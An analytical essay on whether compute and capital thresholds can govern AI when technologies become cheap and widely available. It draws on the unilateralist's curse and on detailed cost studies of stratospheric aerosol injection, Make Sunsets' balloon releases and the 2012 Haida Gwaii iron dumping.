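# Cheap unilateral technologies and the limits of compute and capital thresholds for AI

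## The argument that cheap technology escapes rules based on size

Many laws on risky or important activities apply only above a certain size. In the United States, a bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important and faces closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. A chemical plant needs a permit under a Clean Air Act programme if it could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. A business with annual revenue below $500,000 is exempt from recordkeeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gathers these examples and defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measurable quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such rules spare small firms the cost of compliance and let regulators concentrate on a small number of firms. They work well as long as anyone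 able to do serious harm is large enough to exceed the threshold.

Governments have begun to regulate AI with thresholds based on computation or money. One objection to these thresholds comes from outside AI, where some technologies might let a single actor change conditions for people everywhere. If such a technology were also cheap, and its parts were on general sale, a rule for large facilities and rich organisations would miss most of the people able to use it. A similar objection applies to AI because better methods keep lowering the amount of computation needed for a given capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks this trend as the most widely discussed structural threat to regulation by computing power.

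### The premises

A sounding rocket gives the argument a concrete picture. It is a small research rocket that rises into space and falls back without reaching orbit. NASA flies instruments on such rockets for 5 to 20 minutes at a time, and NASA's *Goddard Glossary* puts their height at about 40 to 80 feet. Now imagine that a few of them, loaded with reflective particles, could cool the whole Earth. (Real cooling on that scale would take a fleet of specialised aircraft and tens of billions of dollars a year, according to SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*.) The argument has no known author in this form. As a reconstruction, it runs:

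1. One use of the technology changes conditions for people everywhere.
2. The means of using it are cheap enough for a great many actors.
3. No choke point remains, that is, no input, supplier or facility that every user needs and that few control.
4. The rule applies only to large facilities or rich organisations.
5. So most of the actors able to use the technology fall outside the rule, and the regulator does not know who they are.

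A cheap technology can still be easy to control if it has a choke point, such as a single licensed supplier. An actor has unilateral access, the ability to use a technology without anyone else's consent or cooperation, only when the technology is both cheap and free of choke points.

The closest published version uses balloons instead of rockets. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner (2019) consider many small high-altitude balloons that campaign groups or individuals might launch, perhaps with a state's quiet sponsorship. They judge the method technically possible and economically feasible, and think it could become prohibitively costly for states to control.

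### "Easy nukes"

The conclusion above concerns who *could* act. Whether anyone *would* is a further matter, and two older pieces of philosophy supply the missing step.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a different outcome to the physicist Leo Szilard's 1933 idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery would be enough, and asks what a government could have done. Secrecy would fail because Szilard could not persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and others would find the method anyway. A ban on physics would leave dismissed students guessing at the reason for it. Confiscation would also fail, because batteries are easy to hide, broken glass is everywhere,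 and no civilisation can give up metal. A few people would eventually use the bomb, out of hatred or curiosity, or for extortion.

Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning that a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under present levels of policing and global governance, the few people who want destruction make catastrophe extremely likely. The more damage each use does, the harder the technology can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen in that time that kills billions from a single release, civilisation probably would not last long. The pathogen is closer to the rocket because one success is enough, and it shows that a technology with planetary-scale effects can be a problem even if not everyone can use it.

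The thought experiment shows what would follow if a real technology lacked its choke point. It does not show that any actual technology will lack one, and Bostrom treats the general hypothesis as open. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving towards easy nukes and warns against relying too heavily on governance as the cure. The warning has some force, because Bostrom's general remedy for Type-1 cases is surveillance close enough to catch anyone who begins to prepare an attack.

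### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning actors can cause harm too. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want the common good and can each act without the others. Each member estimates the value of an act, with some error. A harmful act goes ahead if even one member overestimates its value by enough, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate rather than the average. In one of their examples, twenty advanced nations can each cool the Earth with sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one proceeds, and the global temperature drops by almost a degree.

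The arithmetic is short. Let p be the chance that one actor mistakes the harmful act for a good one, and N the number of actors able to carry it out. Each actor refrains with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, the chance is about 5% with five capable actors, 18% with 20, 50% with 69, and about 99% with 500. Each actor is equally reckless in every case, so the increase comes only from the number of actors.

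The 1% is only an illustration, and p shrinks as the harm becomes more obvious. Bostrom and colleagues model errors as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of actors would mistake an act with a true value of −1 for a beneficial one, so with four actors the risk that at least one makes this mistake is already roughly one half. For an act with a true value of −3, only about one actor in 740 would make the mistake, and it takes about 500 actors to reach the same risk.

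The chance of a harmful act depends heavily on whether the actors judge independently. Suppose that all 500 actors rely on one climate model and go wrong only when that model does. The chance is then 1%, the same as for a single actor, although all 500 may act at once if the model is wrong. If the 500 fall into ten blocs that each judge as one, the chance is a little under 10%. The exponent should therefore be the number of separate judgements, which can be far smaller than the number of actors. With AI the gap may be wide, since one model can run in many copies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that parallel copies need not produce independent outputs, and that deployments that share a model may share its weaknesses. Repeated decisions have the opposite effect, because they add judgements. Five actors who reconsider every year, with independent errors each time, make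 fifty judgements in a decade, which raises the chance to about 40%.

The remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose all rely on actors holding back. Actors can pool their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit when others could also act, or defer to a vote or an existing law. American microbiologists showed similar restraint in 1974, when they paused work on recombinant DNA until attendees at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines. The microbiologists belonged to one profession in one country and could find each other. Hundreds of strangers with rockets would find it harder to hold a vote, and a norm of restraint would not stop someone who wants to cause harm.

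### Leverage and the number of capable actors

N is the only term in the formula that a technology can change quickly, and people usually estimate it from price. *Global Climate Governance in 3D* (Weil 2022) defines the leverage of a climate intervention as the ratio of its expected climate impact to the resources needed to deploy it. The same concept can be applied to any technology as effect per unit of resources.

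Leverage is a ratio, though, so a technology with high leverage can still be very expensive. Leverage also leaves out every requirement other than money. Smith, in *Who could deploy stratospheric aerosol injection*, counts ten states with the technical means to run a programme that would lower global temperature by 1°C by mid-century. Only two of them, the United States and China, could do so against strong opposition. If p is 1%, the risk is just under 10% with ten capable actors and 2% with two. Weil also argues that other states would find it easier to stop one country from dimming the sun than to make it cut its emissions. These findings don't undermine the logic of the argument, but they show that a technology can be cheap for its effect without being open to hundreds of actors, so the second claim needs its own evidence.

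### How AI rules measure size

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training as it processes data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations that training takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. This total is different from a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, so about 10,000 of them would need a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

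A compute threshold limits a rule to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, such as the 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. A capital threshold limits it to developers whose revenue or spending exceeds a set sum. Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, a company that rents out the chips can check it, and it rises with cost and, roughly, with capability. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk, which weakens as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of the same capability.

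Barnett (2026) states in *The Closing Window* that a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. The rocket argument, applied to AI, implies that at least one of these conditions will fail.

### Four costs

"Cheap" can refer to at least four different things, and the argument tends to slide between them.

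Inventors have to find out what works, and followers can learn from the results. In the late 1970s the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, until then the secret of perhaps four governments. Readers could learn it for almost nothing, but they still could not build a bomb. In AI, most of the expense comes before the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about 10% going to the final runs of released models. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were about 23% and 12%. A follower who learns which ideas succeed could skip much of the exploration, although three companies are too few to show how much followers save.

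Building means producing a working example once the method is known. For AI this is the final training run, the only one of the four costs that a compute threshold measures. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A thousandfold drop would take a little over six years at the low figure and about twenty months at the high one.

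An AI model can be copied by duplicating a file, whereas copying a rocket costs about as much as building one. Barnett puts the total size of the leading open models' weights, which anyone can download, at around one terabyte.

The cost of use is the cost of each act. By Barnett's account, a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Running it at scale takes more, because each additional copy needs its own hardware and energy.

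A model can be extremely expensive to invent, expensive to build, and nearly free to copy. A threshold on training compute would cover its developer but none of the later users. That may be enough if the rule takes effect before the weights spread, because every copy descends from one large and visible training run. The argument that cheap technology escapes rules based on size becomes much stronger if building a model also becomes cheap.

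Small actors can gain access to a capability without catching up with the largest ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates an access effect, by which more actors can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, by which a fixed budget buys more than before. The biggest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, and they reach new capabilities first. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether the rest ever catch up depends on whether the capability that matters has a ceiling. It compares two programmers. One wants a model that gets short tasks right, and because accuracy can't exceed 100%, cheap models eventually become as good as expensive ones. The other wants a model that can handle ever longer tasks, where the big spender stays ahead. A danger that begins at a fixed level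 of skill resembles the first case, so regulators would eventually face a great many capable actors.

### What to ask of each technology

For the surveillance he has in mind, Bostrom asks how long a destructive technology takes to deploy, how observable the steps are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from permitted behaviour. Those questions, together with the ones about cost and numbers, give five tests for any supposed planetary-scale lever:

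- What does a planetary effect cost in full? The price of one rocket or one training run is the wrong figure if the effect takes thousands.
- How many actors can pay that sum, have the skill, and withstand opposition, and how many of them judge independently?
- Can outsiders see the preparations or the use in time to respond, and distinguish them from ordinary activity?
- Does one act suffice, or must the actor keep going for years? Sustained effort gives others time to find the actor and intervene.
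- Which choke points remain? A technology can be cheap to use and still depend on something scarce. AI currently does, since a small number of factories make virtually all of the most advanced AI chips.

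## Cooling the planet with stratospheric aerosols

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by throwing sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where the gas turns into droplets of sulfuric acid that reflect a little sunlight back to space. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the average surface temperature fell by about 0.5°C for a year or two and then returned to its earlier level, according to *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015).

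Stratospheric aerosol injection would cool the planet with reflective particles about 20 km up that block around 1% of incoming sunlight. Researchers measure the effect as radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, assume that each million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year lowers the forcing by about 0.125 watts per square metre, and that each watt per square metre changes the temperature by 0.8°C. On these assumptions, a million tonnes a year cools the Earth by about 0.1°C. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) uses the same ratio, with 20 million tonnes for 2°C of cooling. The true ratio could be quite different, because the other estimates of forcing per tonne that Smith and Wagner collect range from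 about 0.6 times theirs to more than eight times.

According to *From Particles to Policy* (2026), the particles stay in the stratosphere for about one year before settling out, so anyone who wants to keep the Earth 1°C cooler has to lift roughly ten million tonnes every year. Unlike Bostrom's imagined pathogen, which needs only one release, sulfate cooling needs an organisation that keeps flying for decades, which gives opponents plenty of time to find it and intervene.

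### The free driver

Cutting emissions has a free-rider problem because each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone. As a result, the world cuts too little. Stratospheric aerosols could have the opposite problem, since they might cost so little that one country could cool the whole planet alone. The country that wants the most cooling would then set the level for all, which Weitzman calls the free-driver effect.

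In Weitzman's model, nation i prefers some level of cooling, xᵢ, and becomes worse off the further the actual level, y, lies from it. Deployment costs nothing, and no treaty binds anyone. Any nation that finds the world too warm adds particles, and the others cannot undo the effect, so the process stops only when the keenest nation is satisfied:

y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

If five nations of equal population want 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0°C of cooling, the free driver is the one that wants 1.0°C, and all five get that much. Weitzman proposes counting a degree too much as three times as bad as a degree too little, because too much cooling is riskier. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the five nations' losses total 2.25 at the free driver's level, 0.50 with no cooling, and 0.45 at the best level, 0.2°C. In this example the free driver leaves the world worse off than if nobody had acted, although other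 preferences could reverse that.

Weitzman proposes a world assembly with votes in proportion to population. It would take three-quarters of the votes to increase the cooling, but only one-quarter to reduce it. Under this rule, the five nations would settle on 0.2°C. Weitzman admits that the proposal is almost surely naive, since very few international votes have bound the losers.

Unlike the unilateralist's curse, the free-driver effect doesn't require anyone to make a mistake, only that nations want different things. But both depend on who can act. If the nation that wants 1.0°C cannot deploy, or cannot withstand the other four, the level drops to 0.5°C. Weitzman writes that any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could put up a sunshade "if unopposed", and much of the later debate is about that condition.

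### What an aircraft programme would take

Smith and Wagner estimated the cost of a modest programme designed to halve the further growth in human-caused forcing. It starts in 2033, a date they chose only for illustration. The programme releases 0.2 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide in its first year, and the annual release rises by the same amount each year, reaching 3 million tonnes in year 15. By then the planet is 0.3°C cooler than it would otherwise have been. They asked aircraft, engine and rocket companies what could carry such loads to about 20 km, and combined the answers with earlier studies.

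| Delivery method | Cost per tonne | Multiple of the new aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| New high-altitude aircraft | $1,400 | 1 |
| Modernised gun | $19,000 | 14 |
| Balloons | about $40,000 | 28 |
| NASA's Global Hawk drone | $70,000 | 50 |
| Falcon Heavy rocket | $71,000 | 50 |
| Older 16-inch gun | $137,000 | 100 |
| Vector rocket | $1.18 million | 850 |
| Virgin Orbit rocket | $2 million | 1,400 |

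The rocket prices include a 95% discount because orbital rockets are built to climb about ten times higher than the particles need to go. Even with the discount, the two small rockets are the most expensive methods. They cost less per launch than a Falcon Heavy but far more per tonne, and only the price per tonne matters when the job takes millions of tonnes.

No existing aircraft is suitable. Airliners cannot fly high enough, business jets stop at about 16 km, and fighters can reach 18 km only in a brief climb. Smith and Wagner therefore sketched a new aircraft about as heavy as a large single-aisle airliner, with roughly double the wing area and four engines instead of two. It would carry 25 tonnes on a five-hour flight, with only one hour at the required altitude. The cargo would be molten sulfur, which the crew would burn on board to make sulfur dioxide. Because the oxygen comes from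 the air, the aircraft would lift only half the weight of the gas it releases. Guns and balloons cannot burn sulfur in flight with existing technology, so they would have to carry the full weight of the gas.

Preparing the programme would cost about $3.5 billion, including $2 billion to develop the airframe and $350 million to modify existing engines. The programme would then cost an average of $2.25 billion a year over 15 years, as the fleet grew from 8 aircraft to 95 and flights increased from about 4,000 a year to 60,000. Sulfur accounts for only 3% of the operating budget, so nearly all the money goes to lifting it.

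These estimates could be wrong. Smith and Wagner doubled their airframe estimate to allow for overruns but call the doubling arbitrary, and a student team at Delft estimated that developing its own design would cost $14 billion. But development is a small part of the total, so doubling its cost raises the cost per tonne by only 7%. Monitoring the climate effects could add more. Smith and Wagner leave it out of their total but mention $3 billion a year as a rough stand-in, which would more than double the annual cost.

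Smith and Wagner also concluded that anyone running such a programme was very unlikely to keep it secret. Even the first year would involve 4,000 flights by airliner-sized aircraft at unusual altitudes. The particles work best when aircraft release them at several latitudes, which Smith and Wagner take to be 15° and 30° north and south. No country spans that range, so the operator would need bases abroad. An operator trying harder to avoid detection might use a single island on the equator. If its aircraft released everything above the island, each tonne would cool less and the fleet would have to grow. If they flew out to the better latitudes, with legs of up to 2,000 miles, the number of aircraft and the total cost would roughly double. Smith adds in Physics World's *Could an anti-global-warming atmospheric spraying programme really work?* that others could deter a programme once they had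 detected it.

The particles would be harder to trace than the aircraft. The stratosphere mixes them so well that investigators could not tell from a sample who released them, unless the manufacturer had tagged them, as *From Particles to Policy* proposes. They would have to identify the operator from its flights, bases and purchases, all of which would be large. The aircraft would take about seven years to develop, or a few years less in a military-style crash programme. Even a rule that covered only large aerospace projects would therefore apply to an aerosol programme years before its first flight.

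### Guns and reusable rockets

Lockley, MacMartin and Hunt (2020), in *An update on engineering issues concerning stratospheric aerosol injection for geoengineering*, reviewed a wider range of technologies, including several that Smith and Wagner had passed over. They still found a new aircraft to be the most dependable and affordable choice, at about $1,000 to $1,500 a tonne. They warn against taking much confidence from the agreement between recent cost studies, because nobody has built a similar aircraft.

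Guns might become much cheaper. In the older estimates, propellant makes up about half the cost and lost shells most of the rest. A gas gun would burn a cheap fuel such as methane, and crews could recover the shells from water and reuse them. Lockley and colleagues think these changes could cut the cost to about a tenth, or roughly $1,900 a tonne for the modernised gun in the table. However, development has stalled. A shell also moves too fast to spread particles gradually, so it would have to burst and release a gas, which probably works less well at the high rates needed for strong cooling. Railguns, which drive a projectile along electrified rails, wear out after 400 to 1,000 shots. Magnetic launchers avoid contact with rails, but nobody has built one for this purpose.

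Lockley and colleagues dispute Smith and Wagner's estimate that rockets would cost fifty times as much as aircraft. Companies such as SpaceX now recover the expensive first stage, which could reduce costs about tenfold once refurbishment becomes routine, and a mass market for rocket flights might reduce them tenfold again. If the first reduction applied in full to the Falcon Heavy's $71,000 a tonne, the price would fall to $7,100, still five times that of the aircraft. Both reductions together would bring it to $710, half the aircraft's price. Lockley and colleagues call rockets' medium-term competitiveness speculative, and in 2020 they expected costs to take one to two decades to become clear. Their optimistic case also requires very large reusable rockets, which few companies build, so cheap launches of this kind would have a choke point.

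### Two million sounding rockets

The rockets in the original argument are much smaller. NASA's *Sounding Rocket Vehicles* lists models that carry up to 1,500 pounds, or 680 kg, and reach heights of 100 to 1,400 km. The performance chart for one of the larger models, the *Black Brant XI*, covers payloads of 181 to 544 kg. Half a tonne per flight is therefore realistic. To lift one million tonnes in a year, an operator would need

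1,000,000 tonnes ÷ 0.5 tonnes per flight = 2,000,000 flights

That is about 5,500 flights a day. Flights at that rate carrying sulfur dioxide would cool the Earth by about 0.1°C, and cooling it by 1°C would take about 20 million flights a year. NASA's sounding rocket programme averaged 22 flights a year in the decade before the National Research Council's *NASA's Sounding Rocket Capabilities* (2010). The agency's 2023 handbook, quoted in New Space Economy's *NASA Sounding Rockets User Handbook*, gives the total since 1959 as some 3,000 missions, about as many as the imagined programme would fly in 13 hours.

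The National Research Council puts the cost of a sounding-rocket mission at $1 million to $2 million. At that price, two million flights would cost $2 trillion to $4 trillion a year, roughly two to four times what the United States spent on defence in 2023. Smith and Wagner's aircraft could deliver the same million tonnes for about $1.4 billion.

Those mission prices cover engineering support and tests that a load of particles would not need, so the price of the rocket alone gives a lower estimate. Flight International reported a NASA order of more than 50 Black Brant rocket systems for $12.7 million, or about $250,000 each. The report is old, and NASA itself supplied some of the hardware for the larger configurations. At that price, rockets would cost about $500 billion a year, some 360 times as much as the aircraft. Mass production would lower the cost, but even a tenfold reduction would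 leave it at $50 billion a year for a tenth of a degree. NASA also gets surplus military motors free, which an outsider could not buy because the law does not allow their sale.

Sharing the work among many groups would not reduce the total number of flights, but using particles that cool more per kilogram would. To match the aircraft's cost for the same cooling, a rocket payload would have to be about 1,400 to 2,900 times as effective per kilogram as sulfur dioxide at NASA's mission prices, or about 360 times at the price of the bare rocket. Using only a small number of rockets would require an even larger gain. A hundred flights carry 50 tonnes, which would have to be 20,000 times as effective per kilogram to replace the one million tonnes of sulfur dioxide needed to cool the Earth by 0.1°C, and 200,000 times as effective to cool it by 1°C.

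*Composite sub-micron solid particles engineered to enable safe, controllable, efficient, and practical* (2026) sets a target of about 0.25 watts per square metre of cooling for each million tonnes of particles, which would stay up for a year. That is twice the effect of sulfur dioxide in Smith and Wagner's base case, but no better per tonne lifted than their aircraft would achieve by carrying sulfur and burning it in flight. Manufactured particles also cost much more than sulfur. *From Particles to Policy* estimates that a full-scale programme would cost about $100 billion a year, assuming that making the particles is the main recurring cost.

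The 100-rocket version looks physically impossible. To block 1% of sunlight everywhere, the particles need a combined area of very roughly 1% of the Earth's surface, or five million square kilometres. If 50 tonnes of material covered that area, each square metre would weigh about 10 micrograms. A sheet of carbon one atom thick weighs more than 70 times as much, and it lets nearly all light through. Very small particles can scatter more light than their cross-section would suggest, but not enough to make up the difference.

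Sounding rockets are therefore not a cheap way to cool the planet. Although many organisations could afford one launch, none could afford the number needed for a planetary effect.

### Ten states and two superpowers

Aircraft are cheap enough that cost alone does not settle which countries could deploy aerosols. Smith and Wagner thought that dozens of countries had the money and expertise for their programme, and noted that about 50 had military budgets above $3 billion. Smith later worked on the stricter count in Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), which identified the ten technically capable states and the two able to proceed against strong opposition.

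The two counts concern different programmes. Horton, Smith and Keith consider a large, fast and uninterrupted deployment that would cool the planet by 1°C by 2050, at about 0.5°C per decade. That is more than twice as fast as the planet is now warming. They do not think this deployment is sensible, but chose it because some influential commentators have discussed something similar. The deployment would need one to ten million tonnes of sulfur a year and a fleet of between just under a hundred and several hundred aircraft.

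The stricter count also depends on who could build the aircraft, not just who could pay for them. Only a few established companies can design large airframes and engines that keep running in thin air. They are based in the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. Smith and Wagner found that existing engines from General Electric or Rolls-Royce could be adapted, which saves the cost of a new engine but leaves the buyer dependent on one of the few suppliers. These companies rely on their home governments for contracts and would be very unlikely to defy them. A billionaire who could afford the aircraft might therefore be unable to buy them if those governments forbade the sale.

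The need for suitable airfields rules out few of the ten states. The aircraft need bases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, because cooling only one hemisphere would push the tropical rain belt towards the other, as SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* explains. Six of the states have such access, India may be close enough to the equator to manage without southern airfields, and Germany, Japan and Canada could probably negotiate access.

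Only two of the ten states, the United States and China, remain once opposition from other states is considered. Horton, Smith and Keith argue that these two are so far ahead of the rest that either could stop a weaker state from deploying aerosols. In their example, India's drug industry depends on ingredients from China, its armed forces rely on Russian equipment and spare parts, and its digital networks are open to attack by both the United States and China. They do not claim to know whether the United States and China could stop each other, and they warn that a dispute could end in war.

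Their historical evidence consists of three Cold War cases. Both superpowers wanted scientific research in Antarctica, and it went ahead under a 1959 treaty. Both came to oppose nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and other countries eventually gave them up too. They disagreed in the third case, when the United States planned to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals and the Soviet Union threatened to destroy them. The Americans released the needles anyway in 1963. The needles weighed only tens of kilograms in total, so one actor could put a ring around the planet with a small payload, although the ring was designed to disperse within a few years.

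The test-ban case supports the argument less well than it first appears. The superpowers signed their treaty in 1963, but France announced a move to underground tests only in 1974, and China made the change only in 1980. France had secret American technical help, and China may have had some too. If a state resisted pressure over aerosols for as long as France did over testing, Smith and Wagner's programme would reach its eleventh year and cool the planet by about 0.2°C. The comparison isn't exact, because a fleet operating from foreign bases is more exposed than a test site, but it suggests that a superpower's objections can take a decade to work. Horton, Smith and Keith call their conclusions provisional.

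### Whether money measures capability

Worries about unilateral use start from the low price, but Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law and policy, objected in 2014 that price is the wrong measure, because a state changing the climate on its own would also need territory, international standing and enough military force to protect the operation from attack. The philosopher John Halstead agrees and considers deployment by a small state or a rich individual vanishingly unlikely. Halstead also thinks even a powerful state would hold back if other major powers dissented, but acknowledges that many experts disagree.

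Halstead adds that the usual cost estimates are probably too low, perhaps by a factor of ten. Ten times Smith and Wagner's average is $22.5 billion a year. That would be too expensive for most small states but not for a country like Russia, which spent about $109 billion on its military in 2023. If larger powers are unlikely to deploy unilaterally, the reason has to be opposition from other states.

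Opponents can respond by imposing sanctions or bombing the airfields. Horton, in an article for SRM360, points out that these penalties would come quickly and fall on one country, whereas the benefits of cooling would take years to appear and would go to everyone. A rational government would therefore look for partners first. Weitzman describes a government that feels it can no longer wait, for example because rising seas threaten Bangladesh or heat is ruining Indian harvests. Such a government might accept sanctions that would deter a government under less pressure.

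The need to keep flying can also work in the deployer's favour. In the first year of Smith and Wagner's programme the cooling is only 0.02°C, so opponents could destroy the fleet with little effect on the climate. After decades of deployment, the particles might be offsetting a full degree of warming. An attack that ended the flights then would bring most of that warming back within a few years, as happened after Pinatubo, and the attackers would suffer it too. Threats of force are therefore most credible early on, and the programme becomes harder to stop after its first decade.

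Researchers also disagree about whether other states could cancel the cooling. In earlier work that Halstead cites, Horton suggested that they could release fluorocarbon gases, which trap heat, or use black carbon to offset the extra reflection. Weitzman assumes that such countermeasures are difficult. If they were cheap and easy, the country that wanted the most cooling could no longer dictate the level. Weitzman's model would then predict no settled outcome, rather than a moderate one, with some states adding particles while others worked against them. Halstead expects the prospect of such a contest to discourage anyone from starting, which is plausible for governments that foresee it.

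Both sides have mostly argued about large programmes, but a small one might meet less resistance. Horton, Smith and Keith describe a deployment big enough to alter the stratosphere worldwide but small enough for a state to deny that it causes significant cross-border harm, the threshold under international law. All ten capable states could begin such a deployment, and some others might be able to if the superpowers paid less attention to it. Once it was under way, governments might become more supportive or more opposed. Even a small start with purpose-built aircraft would require most of the $3.5 billion in preparatory spending. Free-floating balloons are a poor way to lift millions of tonnes, but they need almost no capital, so Lockley and colleagues think they could make early, rogue deployment possible.

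## Small private releases of particles and ocean iron

Make Sunsets, an American company with two founders and a motorhome as its main office, has been sending up sulfur dioxide in balloons since 2022. Its first flights left from Baja California in Mexico. *Confronting our new reality* (2024) describes how co-founder Luke Iseman covered a pot, pumped the gas from it into a balloon, added some helium, closed the balloon with a zip tie and let go. Iseman thinks this was probably the first time anyone had deliberately put sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere.

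### Cooling by the gram

The company sells "cooling credits". Each pays for one gram of sulfur dioxide, which Make Sunsets claims will offset the warming from one tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. A credit once cost $10, according to Freethink's *The startup using balloons to cool the planet*, but Make Sunsets later listed a price of $5 for small one-off purchases and $1 for subscriptions and bulk orders. At $1 a gram, customers pay $1 million per tonne of sulfur dioxide, about 700 times the cost of delivery by Smith and Wagner's aircraft. By November 2025 the company claimed to have sold more than 200,000 credits to about 1,000 customers, though Chalmin (2026), in *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, notes that two undisclosed clients bought over 70% of the credits.

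SRM360's *Make Sunsets* puts the total released since February 2023 at more than 140 kg, from more than 160 balloons. Cooling the Earth by 0.1°C, about the least that might stand out from natural variation, takes roughly one million tonnes a year. The ratio is

1,000,000 tonnes ÷ 0.14 tonnes ≈ 7,000,000

The gap between the annual rates is about twice as large, because Make Sunsets took more than two years to release its 140 kg. Releasing it all in one year would have cooled the Earth by about 14 billionths of a degree. To cool the Earth by 0.1°C, the company would have to launch about 320 million balloons a year, each carrying 3.1 kg, as its largest did. Estimates of the cooling per tonne vary several-fold, but that makes no practical difference at this scale.

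Make Sunsets also claims it could offset a year's new warming for $30 million. Chalmin, who writes for a group that campaigns against geoengineering, objects that the company offers no scientific evidence for this. The aircraft estimates suggest the sum is far too small. At $1,400 a tonne, $30 million would pay to lift about 21,000 tonnes, enough for about 0.002°C of cooling. The planet warms by roughly ten times that each year.

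A richer actor could release more without coming much closer to a global effect. SRM360 estimates that for about $30 million someone could buy a business jet, modify it and release five tonnes in one flight. That is about 35 times Make Sunsets' 140 kg, but only 1/200,000 of the million tonnes.

### Mexico and the Environmental Protection Agency

In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would develop a strategy to ban outdoor experiments, and Make Sunsets moved its launches to Nevada and California. Mexico has not finalised any new regulations, according to *Frequent Questions*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Inside Climate News reports in *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* that the agency had earlier said Mexico had already banned the company, but corrected this.

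That mistake appeared in an April 2025 press release, in which EPA (2025) announced a demand under the Clean Air Act for information from Make Sunsets within 30 days. The agency did not know where the balloons took off or where the gas came from, although officials had identified the company in 2023. Make Sunsets called the demand "political theater". In its reply, which SRM360 reproduces, the company cited an EPA threshold of 100 tons of sulfur dioxide a year.

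Make Sunsets releases less than a thousandth of that amount, so a rule with this threshold would exempt it while still covering anyone able to change the climate. An operator just below the threshold would cool the Earth by about a hundred-thousandth of a degree, and it would take more than 10,000 such operators to reach 0.1°C of cooling.

EPA's *Government Action* reports that in July 2025 the agency was still reviewing whether it could halt the launches, whether it needed new powers from Congress, or whether another agency should take the lead. Chalmin reports that the review was unfinished in February 2026. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* reports that Make Sunsets was still launching that month.

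### Iron off Haida Gwaii

In the summer of 2012, ten years before the first balloons, the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a village company from Old Massett in British Columbia, scattered 100 tonnes of iron sulfate and 20 tonnes of iron oxide in the ocean about 370 km west of Haida Gwaii. Plankton need iron, and many parts of the ocean have little of it. The company and its chief scientist, the American businessman Russ George, wanted a plankton bloom that would feed young salmon. Lavoie (2012) reported in *Dumping of iron in the ocean stirs wave of controversy* that they planned to pay for the project by selling carbon credits.

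The project cost $2.5 million. It was probably the largest release of its kind at the time, since earlier experiments had used about one tonne of iron each, according to The Conversation's *Mixing iron into the north Pacific stirs geo-engineering controversy*. Satellite images showed a large bloom, but scientists told McKnight (2012) that they could not determine the iron's effect, because the company had put it in the path of the Haida eddies, with no isolated patch of water for comparison (*Iron-fertilizing experiment took place in worst possible spot, say scientists*). The release therefore gives little evidence that adding iron to the ocean can have planetary-scale effects, although it does show that a village can afford a large experiment in international waters.

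Old Massett took part, but the wider Haida leadership, the Council of the Haida Nation, said it was "in no way involved", according to AMMSA.

The public learned of the release from the *Guardian* in October 2012, about three months after it happened. *Canadian government 'knew of plans to dump iron into the Pacific'* (Lukacs, 2012) reported signs that the government had heard of the scheme beforehand and not stopped it. The environment ministry replied that it had told the company such a deposit would break the Canadian Environmental Protection Act unless it was legitimate research, and that it had never received an application. The company insisted that the work was lawful research, according to CityNews 1130's *Feds, Haida at odds over iron dust deposited in ocean* (2012).

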